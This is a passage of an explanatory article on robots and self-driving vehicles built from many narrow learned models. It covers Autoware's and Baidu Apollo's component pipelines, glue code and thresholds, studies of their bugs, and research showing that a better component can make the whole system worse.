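# Robots and vehicles built from many narrow learned models

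## What it means to build a machine from many narrow models

A robot or a self-driving car turns sensor readings into movement many times a second. Engineers have usually divided this work among separate pieces of software, each with one job. One program finds the traffic lights in a camera image, another estimates where a pedestrian will walk, another chooses a path, and ordinary code passes results between them. Researchers call this arrangement a modular pipeline or a stack. According to *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), it has been the predominant way to build self-driving vehicles since the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race for driverless vehicles run by the US Defense Department's research agency. Simpler robots are built the same way. *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021) compares the software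 of a self-driving car with that of a home cleaning robot and finds that they implement the same principle differently.

Many of the pieces are now neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from examples rather than from written rules. Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the network until its outputs fit the examples. The main alternative to the pipeline is one large network that turns sensor data into movement.

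### A car approaches a crossing

The public documentation for Autoware, an open-source driving system, lists each part's inputs and outputs. Suppose a car running Autoware approaches a crossing with a traffic light while a woman is walking toward the kerb.

The chain starts with sensing. Cameras supply images, and radar adds its readings. Lidar measures distance with laser light and supplies a point cloud, which is thousands of points in space where the light struck something. A localization component estimates the car's position and speed, and a stored map supplies the lane locations.

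Detection comes next. Autoware's *Perception component design* describes neural networks that take the point cloud, the images or both, and return a list of objects. Each object has a position and one of only twelve classes, which include car, bicycle, pedestrian, animal and "unknown". The woman is one entry in this list, recorded as a pedestrian a certain number of metres ahead and to the right.

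The tracking component gives each object an identity that persists across successive lists and works out its velocity, so the entry now describes a particular pedestrian walking toward the road at, say, 1.4 metres per second. The prediction component takes the tracked objects and the map and returns possible future paths, with a probability for each. It might give a 70% probability that the pedestrian will cross and 30% that she will stop at the kerb. In parallel, the traffic-light recognition component takes camera images and the map and returns the colour of each signal and the direction of any arrow.

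According to Autoware's *Planning*, the planner takes in the predicted objects, the signal colours, the map, and the car's own position and motion. It also uses two cruder inputs, a set of raw obstacle points and a grid that marks blind spots. It produces a trajectory, which is a series of precise positions with a speed and an acceleration at each. Here the trajectory stops the car short of the crossing. The control component then compares the trajectory with the car's actual motion and, according to Autoware's *Control*, sends out a target steering angle, speed and acceleration. For vehicles that take pedal or torque commands, another program converts these targets.

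Then the whole chain runs again. The self-driving car in *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture* has to issue a fresh control command ten times a second.

### Components, interfaces and glue code

A component model is a learned model trained for one task and used as one part of a larger machine, such as the network that finds objects in the point cloud. Some components are not learned models. Autoware's default planner follows written rules, and its controllers use standard formulas from control engineering. The stack is the whole arrangement of component models and code that turns sensor data into movement. Surveys of the field use the word this way, but Autoware's *Architecture overview* uses it for each of Autoware's seven layers. A component is upstream of those that use its output, and they are downstream of it, so the object detector is upstream of the planner.

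An interface is the agreed form in which one component passes information to the next, such as a list of objects with their positions and classes. It lets engineers change one component without changing the others. In an example from Autoware, a developer replaces the standard detector with a network specialised in construction cones. The tracker, planner and controller can stay the same because they still receive a list of objects. One setting also swaps the rule-based planner for a learned one, and the outputs keep the same form.

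When components pass information in an agreed format, anything the format leaves out doesn't reach the next component. A man on crutches and a teenager about to sprint for a bus both reach the planner as "pedestrian". Kapse (2026) makes the general criticism in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a bounding box and a class label omit context that could have improved the decision.

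Glue code is hand-written code that connects, filters, selects or corrects the outputs of component models. Autoware has a lot of it. An "object merger" combines the lists from several detectors into one. An "interpolator" uses the tracker's results to keep an object on the list when the detector briefly misses it, so the woman stays on the list even if a lamp post hides her for a tenth of a second. The tracker accepts up to twelve streams of detections. For each stream, an engineer fills in a settings file that records whether to trust its estimates of an object's size, class and orientation, and whether it may start a new track. A wrong entry in that file could spoil the output of a good detector.

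### How many parts, and trained how

People arguing about these machines often conflate how many parts a machine has with whether its learned parts are trained separately or jointly.

Most of the confusion comes from the phrase "end-to-end", which Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call "increasingly overloaded" in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. In its narrowest sense, it means one network that maps a camera image straight to a steering command. The robotaxi company Waymo uses it that way in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), where it warns against "pure" end-to-end designs. But in a March 2025 podcast interview, Dragomir Anguelov, who heads AI foundations at Waymo, used the phrase to mean a way of training rather than an architecture. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," he said, as reported in Understanding AI's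 *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

His usage is the clearer one. To train a detector and a planner separately, engineers give the detector images on which people have drawn boxes, and adjust it until its boxes match the drawn ones. They train the planner on its own examples. A typical detection score penalises a misplaced box around a parked car behind the vehicle about as heavily as the same error in the box around the woman at the kerb, although only the second error matters to the stop.

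End-to-end training starts with the final output of the chain of models. The machine outputs a trajectory, and the training program compares it with what a human driver did in the same situation. The difference is the error. The program computes how much each adjustable number in the planner contributed to that error, then works backward through the planner's inputs to do the same for each number in the detector. It shifts all these numbers slightly to reduce the error, so the detector improves in ways that help the car drive.

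This works only if every step between the camera and the trajectory is differentiable, meaning that a small change in a step's input produces a small, computable change in its output. Much glue code fails this condition. If a rule keeps every object with a confidence above 0.5, then moving the confidence from 0.60 to 0.61 changes nothing downstream, so training can't pass the error back through the rule to the models before it. In the self-driving stacks that *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) criticised, perception and prediction already met the condition, but planning did not. The paper proposed training a learned planner jointly with perception, so that the needs of driving would determine how good perception had to be, rather than an arbitrary requirement that bounding boxes be accurate to the centimetre.

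Han, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *NeuPAN*, a paper on robot navigation, that modules in stacks trained this way exchange learned features, which are lists of numbers with no fixed human meaning, while modules in a classic pipeline exchange boxes. In these stacks, information also flows between modules in both directions. The paper's example is UniAD, a driving system whose separate perception, prediction and planning modules all train toward the final plan. Waymo's present system also belongs in this group, judging by the description in the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025).

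With the two questions apart, four designs fall into place.

| Design | Number of parts | Training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written pipeline | Many | None; engineers write the rules | The "classical robotics approach" that the start-up Wayve set out to replace in 2017 |
| Separately trained components | Several to dozens | Each component model learns its own task from its own data | Autoware with its default settings |
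| Jointly trained components | Usually a few | The error in the final action adjusts every learned part | UniAD |
| Single general model | One | The error in the final action adjusts the one network | Wayve's driving network, as the company presents it |

A single general model is one network trained on many tasks that maps sensor data and a goal to actions. It needs the goal because the same view of a crossing calls for different steering depending on whether the route goes left or straight on. Guan and colleagues count this ambiguity among the main limits of early camera-to-steering systems. A single network can also be as narrow as any component model. ALVINN, a road-following system from 1989, was one network with 29 units in its middle layer, and it chose how sharply to turn from a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a coarser laser image.

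Real machines do not always fit in one row. Understanding AI points out that Wayve's own diagram of its single network contains a "safety expert sub-system", about which the company has published little. A stack can also move between rows one piece at a time. Autoware's *Detailed architectural interface* describes a plan to move from the traditional stack to learned planning, then to learned perception as well, then to one monolithic model, and finally to a hybrid. According to Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*, the learned planner in the first of these steps still takes in boxes and a map position. A stack can therefore be learned almost throughout and still have no joint training.

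### Why engineers chose narrow components

The first reason to use narrow models was that their training data was easier to collect. To teach a network the colours of traffic lights, a team needs photographs of traffic lights with the colours marked, which it can collect without recording complete journeys. A network that learns the whole task from human drivers needs recordings of good driving in every kind of situation, including rare ones. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) states that such a network should learn the right internal representations, "assuming enough expert driving data". For most of the field's history, nobody had enough. The shortage matters most once the car is moving, because a small mistake takes it into positions that careful human drivers seldom reach, where the recordings offer little guidance and another mistake is more likely. Guan and colleagues describe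 errors compounding in this way until the car leaves its route or hits something.

Dividing the system into modules also suits the way companies work. Vision specialists can improve the detector while motion-planning specialists improve the planner, as long as both respect the interface. Engineers can also test each module separately. If they know which objects are in a scene, they can check whether the detector found them all, as Understanding AI points out in explaining why Waymo kept separate modules. When the car brakes for no reason, they can check whether the detector reported a nonexistent object or the planner overreacted to a real one. A single network from camera to steering may have no intermediate output to inspect.

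The shortage of data is a weaker argument for narrow models now than it was in 2015, because fleets keep recording more driving. The argument from testing is as strong as it ever was, except that joint training weakens it somewhat because learned features are harder to check than a list of bounding boxes.

### The series rule

Suppose a chain has $n$ stages, every stage must succeed for the machine to succeed, and the stages fail independently. Then the success rate of the whole is the product of the stages' rates:

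$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If a task requires ten stages to succeed, and each does so 99% of the time independently of the others, the machine completes the task about 90% of the time ($0.99^{10}$). To reach 99% overall, each stage would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. This calculation can't predict whether a single network doing the whole task would succeed more or less than 90% of the time. Only a test on the whole task can show that.

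The arithmetic is correct, but its assumptions rarely hold exactly. For one thing, the stages do not all have to succeed every time. Autoware's interpolator is meant to cover brief misses by the detector, and a stack that runs ten times a second can try again a tenth of a second later. If the rule applied to every cycle, the car above would have only a 37% chance of getting through one second without a failure ($0.99^{100}$), and driving would be impossible.

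Independence is doubtful too. Low sun can blind the traffic-light recogniser and the pedestrian detector in the same instant. Perhaps surprisingly, this helps the chain's total. If the same 1% of crossings defeated all ten stages, the machine would succeed at the other 99%; if no two stages ever failed at the same crossing, it would succeed at 90%. The independent case, at 90.4%, is therefore close to the worst one. (For a backup, which has to work precisely when the main part fails, shared failures do harm instead.)

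A tracker may score 99% when tested on hand-corrected detections but do worse on the detector's actual output. The product of the success rates is exact, whether or not the stages are independent, if each $p$ is the stage's success rate in cases where every earlier stage succeeded. Testing each part separately does not usually measure that rate.

Finally, the rule treats every stage as either right or wrong, but many errors are matters of degree. Han and colleagues describe a robot moving through clutter. Its detector draws a box slightly off an obstacle's true position, and the box cannot follow the obstacle's irregular shape, so the planner has to keep a wider safety margin. These small errors add up along the pipeline, and the robot gets stuck in front of a gap it could have passed through, even though no single stage has failed by its own test.

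## Baidu Apollo: 28 models inside one driving system

Apollo is an open-source driving system from the Chinese internet company Baidu, so outsiders can count the learned models in it and see what connects them. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) did this for Apollo 5.0, a 2019 version, in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*. They found 28 models in its 621,324 lines of code. These models handled traffic lights, lane lines, obstacles and the future paths of other road users.

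Apollo 5.0 has been superseded, but the open-source project kept its basic layout for years. *A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) covers the code up to November 2023 and lists perception, prediction, planning and control as separate modules. *Moving Forward* (Wang, Maleki and colleagues, 2024) also classes Apollo as modular, though it reports that most current driving systems favour a single complex model. None of these studies examined the software in Baidu's current driverless taxis, so the count of 28 applies only to the 2019 code.

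### Finding the models

Apollo loads each trained network from its own file. The file extension shows which framework (a software library for building and running neural networks) produced it. Caffe files end in ".caffemodel", for instance, and PyTorch files end in ".pt". Peng and colleagues listed the frameworks Apollo used, searched for their file extensions, and sorted the results by hand, leaving out duplicates and outdated files.

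The researchers found the code that runs each model and worked outward to see what the model was connected to. They traced its input back to a sensor or a message from another model, and its output forward to where the code published it as a message for other parts of the system. The code in between served the model, and they read it to find out what it did. Apollo's developers confirmed many of the results.

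| Task | Networks listed | How they relate |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 4 | One finds the light; three classify its colour, each for a different shape of light |
| Lane lines | 4 | Alternatives, in two designs |
| Obstacles | 9 | Four alternative camera detectors, one network that extracts features of each object, and four networks for three types of lidar |
| Future paths | 14 | Ten for vehicles in various situations, four that work together on pedestrians |

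These add up to 31, not 28. Peng and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but counting the four pedestrian networks as one model would remove it. That would be reasonable because the four networks carry out successive steps of one prediction.

### One traffic light, step by step

Suppose a car running Apollo 5.0 approaches a crossing where an upright traffic light shows red. The software first looks up the car's position on a high-definition map, which stores the locations of lanes, crossings and signals. The map contains a light at this crossing, so the software searches the part of the camera images where the light should appear.

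A detection network draws boxes around possible lights and gives each box a score. Some boxes have a negative area, which is impossible, so a hand-written function removes them. When two boxes overlap by 60% or more, the code drops one, because both probably surround the same light.

Apollo has separate recognition networks for horizontal, vertical and square lights. Here the code sends the box to the network for vertical lights, which returns a probability for each of four answers: red, yellow, green and "black". Black means that the colour is uncertain, as it may be when a light is blinking. If the sun is low, the network might return 0.46 for red, 0.06 for yellow, 0.05 for green and 0.43 for black. Red has the highest probability, but the code accepts a colour only if its probability exceeds 0.5, so it records the light as black.

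The last step is a tracker, which contains no learned model. It stores the light's recent colours and corrects results that don't fit the sequence. If the light was a steady red a moment ago, the tracker changes a result of black back to red, and the car stops. It also applies rules about the order of colours, such as that a yellow light doesn't turn directly to green.

The system used two networks, but a hand-written rule determined the final answer. The rule helps when glare or a passing truck spoils a few images. It could also cause harm, because the tracker may briefly keep reporting green if the light changes while the recogniser's output is uncertain. The order of colours also varies by country. In Britain, red and amber show together just before green, so a developer there would have to check whether the yellow-to-green rule still made sense.

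### How the models feed one another

The traffic-light detector passes its bounding boxes only to a recogniser, which has nothing to classify if the detector misses the light. This is the simplest of the three kinds of connection between models that Peng and colleagues describe.

In other places, one model's output corrects another's. Apollo uses the lane lines to calibrate the camera, then uses the calibrated camera to adjust the positions of obstacles. A small calibration error can shift those positions by several metres. Suppose the camera sits 1.5 metres above a flat road and the software calculates how far away a car is by using the point where its tyres touch the ground. At 50 metres, that point lies 1.7 degrees below the horizon. If the lane lines give a camera tilt that is wrong by 0.2 degrees, the calculated distance can be about 57 metres, even if the obstacle detector's box is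 perfect.

Apollo also combines the outputs of several models as input to another. To predict the path of a car in a lane, one part of the prediction network processes the car's past movement, which comes from the obstacle detectors, and another part processes the lane lines. These two inputs are not fully independent, because the lane lines also help to adjust the obstacle positions. An error in the lane lines can therefore reach the predictor through both inputs.

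### What the glue code decides

Much of Apollo's glue code consists of cut-off values that determine which model outputs the system uses. Peng and colleagues collected the values below, and users can change all but the first.

| Part | Rule | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | Drop a box if its overlap with another reaches | 60% |
| Traffic lights | Accept a colour if its probability exceeds | 0.5 |
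| Lane lines (DarkSCNN network) | Minimum confidence for a detection | 0.95 |
| Camera obstacles | Minimum confidence for a detection | 0.4 |
| Lidar obstacles | Minimum score for treating something as an object | 0.5 |
| Lidar obstacles | Minimum confidence for keeping a cluster of points | 0.1 |
| Lidar obstacles | Minimum number of points in a cluster | 3 |

The threshold of 0.1 keeps clusters even when the lidar network is very unsure about them. That makes sense if a missed obstacle is worse than a false one and later steps can discard false ones. Each network has its own confidence scale, so a score of 0.4 from one can mean something quite different from 0.4 from another. The threshold for lane lines is more than nine times as high, but that doesn't mean Apollo is more than nine times as strict about them.

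A cut-off therefore suits one particular trained model. If engineers retrain the camera detector and the new version finds the same obstacles but gives them lower scores, the old cut-off will discard good detections. Peng and colleagues warn that the code has to change along with the models. Engineers call this kind of dependence between parts entanglement.

Glue code also chooses which model to run, if any, and a wrong choice would make even an excellent predictor useless. Xu, Xiao and colleagues, who helped build the prediction module at Baidu, describe how its code chooses in *Data Driven Prediction Architecture for Autonomous Driving* (2020). The code first works out whether the scene is an intersection or an ordinary road, what type each obstacle is, and whether it needs caution. For a pedestrian, it runs a network that takes nearby people into account and predicts four seconds of movement.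 For a vehicle that needs caution, it runs a network whose input includes an image of the vehicle's surroundings, 40 metres on a side, with the lanes, traffic rules and other road users drawn in. Peng and colleagues add that the code can mark an obstacle as ignorable, in which case no model predicts its path.

Vehicles of normal priority get a different treatment. At an intersection, a network estimates only what the driver intends, for example 0.4 for going straight, 0.4 for turning left and 0.2 for turning right. Ordinary code then generates candidate trajectories for each intention and scores them with this formula:

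$$\text{posterior} = \frac{1}{Z} \times \text{prior} \times e^{-C}$$

The prior is the network's probability for the intention, and $Z$ scales the results so that they add up to 1. The cost $C$ is a weighted sum of penalties for acceleration, sharp cornering at speed, and coming close to the path Apollo's own car has planned. Suppose the best trajectories for going straight, turning left and turning right have costs of 1, 2 and 0.2. Before scaling, their scores are about 0.147, 0.054 and 0.164. The right turn scores highest, although the network gave it half the probability of either alternative.

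Xu and colleagues report that the right weights in $C$ differ greatly between districts and times of operation. Tuning them by hand was slow, so Baidu's engineers replaced manual tuning with a program that learns the weights from recorded trajectories of real road users. They report an efficiency gain of roughly 400%.

Finally, glue code merges what the sensors detect. Apollo tracks obstacles separately by camera and by lidar and adds the radar's detections. The Hungarian algorithm matches the results that most probably belong to the same object. A Kalman filter, a standard formula for combining uncertain measurements, then turns each group into one estimate of position and speed. A settings file lets users choose which sensors to include.

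The number 28 is misleading in the series rule, which multiplies the success rates of successive stages, because many of the models are alternatives that never run together. A car with one type of lidar, facing one upright traffic light and one pedestrian, would need about seven: the light detector, one colour recogniser, one lane model, one camera detector, the feature extractor, one lidar model and the pedestrian predictor. If each model independently succeeded 99% of the time, a chain of 28 would succeed about 75% of the time and a chain of seven about 93%. Even the seven don't form a simple chain, because the lidar model can find a pedestrian that the camera model has missed.

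### Weak points in Apollo 5.0

The alternative models create a maintenance problem. A developer picks one of the four camera detectors by editing a settings file, but some of them may have been trained on less data or use an older method. Peng and colleagues warn that choosing an outdated one could endanger lives. They want tools that help developers choose a model for a given city or situation.

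Apollo's models also came from several frameworks, including Caffe, PyTorch and Baidu's own PaddlePaddle. This creates extra work, because developers have to maintain separate code for each framework. Earlier research had also found that a model can perform slightly differently when engineers move it from one framework to another. This may be a weakness in Apollo, but Peng and colleagues did not measure it.

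The map is a more serious concern. The software uses it to decide whether to look for a traffic light and to help remove buildings from the lidar data, and some of the prediction models use it at junctions. If a city moves a signal and nobody updates the map, several good models can go wrong at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Results from Xu and colleagues suggest how much the prediction models gain from such context. In Sunnyvale, California, a network that used only a vehicle's past movement was wrong by 1.33 metres on average over three seconds. Adding a picture of the surroundings cut the average error to 0.77 metres. Some of that gain came from seeing other road users rather than from the map, and the experiment didn't test an outdated map.

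Apollo's developers had 621 files of automatic tests, which ran on every new build but executed only 33.9% of the functions in the code, 21.5% of the lines and 13.3% of the branches. A branch is one possible outcome of a condition, such as a confidence falling below 0.5, so most of the decisions in the code had at least one outcome that the automatic tests didn't cover. Coverage was considerably higher for the perception code. Developers told the researchers that they had tested it more because so much of the system depends on it.

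These figures leave out simulation and road trials, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that much of the effort went into testing the networks. But the code around the networks runs often. The researchers replayed about ten seconds of recorded driving and logged which methods (small units of code) ran. In perception and prediction, 709 of 1,994 methods ran at least once, and each of those ran 1,965 times on average. Elsewhere in Apollo, only 3.5% of methods ran. A mistake in the frequently run code would have many chances to cause a problem, although one short recording with default settings is a small sample.

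### Where developers found the bugs

*A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) examined 499 bugs that developers of Apollo and Autoware had fixed by mid-2019. Planning had the most, with 135. Perception had 83, localization 57, and trajectory prediction only 8. Of the 140 bugs that directly affected driving, 90 were in planning. In both systems, the planner of that period calculated a path with mathematical optimisation and had no learned model at its core.

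The study counted repairs to code, so it can't show that the learned parts were more reliable than the hand-written ones. If a network fails to detect pedestrians at dusk, the remedy is usually more training data, which may never appear as a bug fix. The counts also depend on where developers look, and Garcia and colleagues think it reasonable that developers concentrate on planning, since it makes the major driving decisions.

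Only 5 of the 499 bugs came from misuse of an interface between the system's own components. This category covers programming mistakes such as calling functions in the wrong order or reading data incorrectly, so the low count doesn't show that the components worked well together. A detector can use the interface correctly and still supply positions that the planner handles badly.

The later study by Chen and colleagues gives a different impression. They classified 1,331 fixes by both the kind of mistake and the kind of repair. Repairs to the way modules work together made up 12.4% of fixes for Apollo and 4.6% for Autoware. Repairs to the flow of data through the code made up another 11.2% and 14.4%, respectively. The true share of integration problems may be higher, because the study included only fixes that changed a single file, and a repair that has to change the code on both sides of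 an interface would often touch at least two.

In one of their examples, a program received traffic light colours from two sources, the car's own perception and an external one. It was supposed to delete the perception data when it became too old, but instead it deleted the external data and kept the old colours. Even if the networks had classified every light correctly, the car would still have had the wrong information. Replacing one variable name fixed the bug.

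### Deciding which model to improve

Apollo has unusually many models, but other software combines models in similar ways. In *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems*, Sens, Knopp and colleagues (2024) examined 26 open-source applications in detail, most of them unrelated to driving, and found several models in 23 of them. A chatbot program had the most, with 18. The most common arrangement, used in 15 applications, was to offer alternative models for the same task. Seven applications passed one model's output to another, and two merged the outputs of several models.

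Sens and colleagues found no standard method for any of this. One program for detecting falls chose among its models with a list of 19 "if" statements. Only a third of the 2,928 projects in their wider sample had any unit tests, which check small pieces of code separately, and in those projects the tests directly covered a median of 6% of functions. Although this measure differs from the one used for Apollo, Apollo's testing was probably better than average for open-source software with learned models, but that average is too low a standard for a car.

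It is also hard to know which of many models to improve. Peldszus, Knopp and colleagues (2025), in *Towards ML-Integration and Training Patterns for AI-Enabled Systems*, use the example of a student racing car that drives between coloured cones. A camera network finds the cones and their colours, a lidar network measures their positions, and a fusion program combines the results. The usual training rewards the camera network for drawing tighter boxes around the cones, but this helps the car little because the lidar already provides accurate positions. Missing fewer cones would help more, even if the camera network also produced some false detections, because the fusion program can discard those.

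When the whole car fails a test, engineers have to trace the failure back to a model by hand. After retraining that model, they cannot be sure the car will drive better. Testing every combination of model versions soon becomes impractical, since seven models with two versions each already give 128 combinations.

Peldszus and colleagues propose training the models against the output of the whole perception pipeline, which in the racing car is the final list of cones. If all the models are updated together and the camera network gets a cone's colour wrong, the shared error also penalises the lidar network, even if it got the position right. They therefore suggest updating one model at a time, choosing the one more likely to be at fault. They had not built or tested this when they published the idea. In a system like Apollo 5.0, hard cut-offs in the glue code, such as the 0.5 rule for traffic-light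 colours, would make this training harder.

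## An experiment in which a better part made the whole worse

Before engineers install a new version of a component model, they usually check that it beats the old one on its own test. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that this check can mislead. They gave a small perception system a depth model with a better score and retrained the detectors that depended on it, but most of the detectors' scores fell.

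They call this a self-defeating improvement. Engineers replace an upstream model $v$ with a new version $v'$ that does better on its own test, then retrain every downstream model on the new inputs. The improvement is self-defeating if at least one downstream model still does worse on its own test than before. This is a harder problem than an outdated cut-off in Apollo, which engineers can simply adjust, because retraining has not fixed it.

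### One depth model and two detectors

The system measures distance with two cameras mounted side by side. The closer an object is, the more its position shifts sideways between the two images. This shift, measured in pixels, is called the disparity. A neural network estimates the disparity at every pixel of the left image, and ordinary code converts the result into a cloud of points like a lidar's. Two separately trained networks then use the images and the points, one to find cars and the other to find pedestrians.

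Wu and colleagues trained two versions of the depth model on KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes. They trained the old version to minimise the error in distance and the new one to minimise the error in disparity. The average disparity error on the test was 1.28 for the old version and 1.21 for the new one.

The experiment used two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet. The table gives each one's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones. A detection counts as correct only if its three-dimensional box overlaps the true box by at least 70% for cars or 50% for pedestrians.

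| Detector | Old depth model | New depth model | True depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Car detection fell by about one point with both designs. Each result is a single figure without a margin of error, so a drop that small would be weak evidence on its own. But a second score, for boxes seen from above, also fell by about a point with both.

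On pedestrians, Point-RCNN lost almost seven points, a fifth of its score. Frustum PointNet's three-dimensional score hardly changed, though its bird's-eye-view score fell from 50.49 to 48.29. The paper's text discusses only the Frustum PointNet figures, so it calls three-dimensional pedestrian detection unchanged and omits Point-RCNN's loss, the largest in the experiment.

Every detector scored at least 19 points higher with the true depth than with the old model's depth. Better depth can help a great deal, so the new model must have reduced errors that mattered little to the detectors.

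### Where the new depth model was worse

Distance is a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40 pixels, and a model that estimates 39 makes the calculated distance 26 centimetres too long. At 40 metres the disparity is only 10 pixels, and the same one-pixel mistake adds 4.4 metres. Training on distance therefore puts more weight on getting far points right than training on disparity, which penalises both mistakes equally.

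The new model cut the disparity error from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres, but raised it from about 1.11 to 1.20 beyond that. (The caption of the paper's table reverses this, but the numbers and the text agree.) The overall average still improved because, judging by these figures, about four-fifths of the points were nearby, but most of the cars were relatively far away.

That can't explain the pedestrian result, because the test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new depth model was better. But the detector had also trained on people farther away, whose point clouds were now noisier, and Wu and colleagues suspected that this noise made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. They removed everyone beyond 20 metres from the training examples and ran the comparison again. This time the new depth model scored higher with both detector designs, by 34.20 to 30.53 for Point-RCNN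 and by 46.14 to 44.10 for Frustum PointNet.

This is good support for the explanation, but Point-RCNN's 34.20 is still just under the 34.42 it scored with the old depth model and all the training examples. A detector trained without distant pedestrians would also be of limited use on the road, since a car at 50 km/h covers 20 metres in about 1.4 seconds.

I think the new depth model wasn't really better, because the test measured exactly what it had been trained on. Measured in metres, the old version might well have been more accurate. But a team responsible only for depth could reasonably have chosen the same test, and it could not have foreseen the problem with the detectors from its own results.

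### Three places where the loss can arise

To explain such cases, Wu and colleagues split the downstream model's error into three parts. Write $w \circ v$ for a detector $w$ working on the output of a depth model $v$, and $L$ for the average error of the final result. Three ideal detectors serve as reference points:

- $w^*$ is the best possible detector with access to all the original data.
- $w^\dagger$ is the best possible detector that has to work with the output of $v$.
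- $w^\dagger_H$ is the best detector of the chosen design, again working with the output of $v$.

The gap between the actual detector and the ideal is then

$$L(w \circ v) - L(w^*) = \underbrace{L(w^\dagger \circ v) - L(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{L(w^\dagger_H \circ v) - L(w^\dagger \circ v)}_{\text{downstream approximation error}} + \underbrace{L(w \circ v) - L(w^\dagger_H \circ v)}_{\text{downstream estimation error}}$$

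Upstream error comes from information that the depth model lost or distorted. Approximation error arises when the detector's design is too simple to use the information that remains. Estimation error arises when the design could use that information, but training on limited examples didn't find the right settings.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ideal detector would miss 5% of pedestrians. The best detector using the old depth estimates would miss 12%, the best of those with the chosen design would miss 15%, and the one that training actually produced would miss 20%. The upstream error is then 7 points, the error from the choice of design is 3, and the estimation error is 5. If a new depth model cut the upstream error to 5 points but raised the estimation error to 9, the detector would miss 22%.

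Wu and colleagues attribute the loss in car detection to upstream error, because the new model was worse at the distances where most cars were. They attribute the loss in pedestrian detection to one of the two downstream errors, without determining which. The method is limited because measuring the three terms directly would require ideal detectors, which nobody has. They had to infer the cause by changing the training examples and observing the result. The distinction is still useful for choosing a repair. For instance, more training examples reduce estimation error but can't restore information that the depth model has destroyed.

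### Two errors that cancel

A downstream model that uses two upstream models can also get worse when one of them improves, if their errors used to cancel. Suppose two models estimate the distance to an obstacle, each with a typical error of 1 metre. Whenever one overestimates, the other underestimates by the same amount, so their average is exactly right. An engineer then replaces one of them with a model whose typical error is only half a metre but is unrelated to the other's. Even the best weighted average of the two is now off by about 0.45 metres. Retraining the downstream model can't fix this, because the information that made the errors cancel is gone.

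Wu and colleagues call the extra term upstream compatibility error, meaning the loss that occurs because one upstream model isn't the best match for the other. It can also grow when an improved model starts making the same predictions as the other, so that the second set of predictions gives the downstream model no new information. The researchers illustrated both cases with small constructed examples and did not look for them in the driving system.

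Engineers at Google had described the general problem earlier, in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). The paper lists entanglement among the things that make systems with learned models hard to maintain, and summarizes it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". One example is a model that corrects the output of another model. Engineers who stack several such corrections can reach what the paper calls an improvement deadlock, in which making any single model more accurate makes the whole system worse. The paper drew on experience and reported no experiment, so *Fixes That Fail* supplied some of the missing evidence, though on a far smaller system.

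### Finding the component to blame

If a better part can make the machine worse, component scores are a poor guide to what engineers should work on next. To decide more directly, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues paid people online to correct one component's output by hand, fed the corrected output back into the system, and asked other people to judge the final result (*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, 2016).

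The system wrote captions for photographs. A visual detector listed words for what it detected in a photograph, a language model turned the words into 500 candidate captions without access to the photograph, and a reranker picked the best one. On 1,000 photographs, 57.8% of the original captions were satisfactory.

| Hand-corrected component | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
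| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than correcting the visual detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. Correcting only the activities in the detector's list (words such as "holding") lowered the share slightly, to 57.1%. The language model sometimes couldn't build a sensible sentence from the right words, and in one case produced "A woman holding an office". In another case, someone corrected the list for a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses by removing the word "computer". The language model assigned such a bear a low probability, and the new caption mentioned a person instead.

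Nobody retrained the language model in these tests, so they don't show self-defeating improvements in the strict sense. The corrections were also closer to perfect than a real new version usually is. But the whole set cost only $1,850. The same method would suit a driving stack whose components exchange lists of objects. Engineers could correct the detector's boxes by hand in a few hundred recorded scenes and see whether the planned path improved. This wouldn't work where components exchange learned features.

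### Stricter interfaces and calibration

Wu and colleagues suggest several remedies but test none of them. One is to constrain a model's output so that the models downstream receive something closer to what the old version produced. Sculley and colleagues describe a cruder form of this idea, keeping a frozen copy of the old output until engineers have checked the new one. This protects the downstream models from unexpected changes, but they use outdated information in the meantime, and someone has to maintain both versions.

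Calibration is another way to tighten an interface. A detector is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. This would help with cut-offs like those in Apollo, because a confidence of 0.5 would mean the same thing before and after an update. It would probably have done little for the car detector, because an accurate margin of error doesn't make a depth estimate more precise.

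Calibrating each part separately doesn't guarantee a calibrated whole, either. Baral (2026), in *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose*, simulated a robot crossing the path of a moving obstacle. One module estimates the obstacle's position, with a typical error $\sigma_p$ of 0.3 metres, and another estimates its speed, with a typical error $\sigma_v$ of 0.2 metres per second. Both report their errors correctly. The typical error in the obstacle's predicted position after $H$ seconds is

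$$\sigma_H = \sqrt{\sigma_p^2 + H^2\sigma_v^2 + 2H\rho\,\sigma_p\sigma_v}$$

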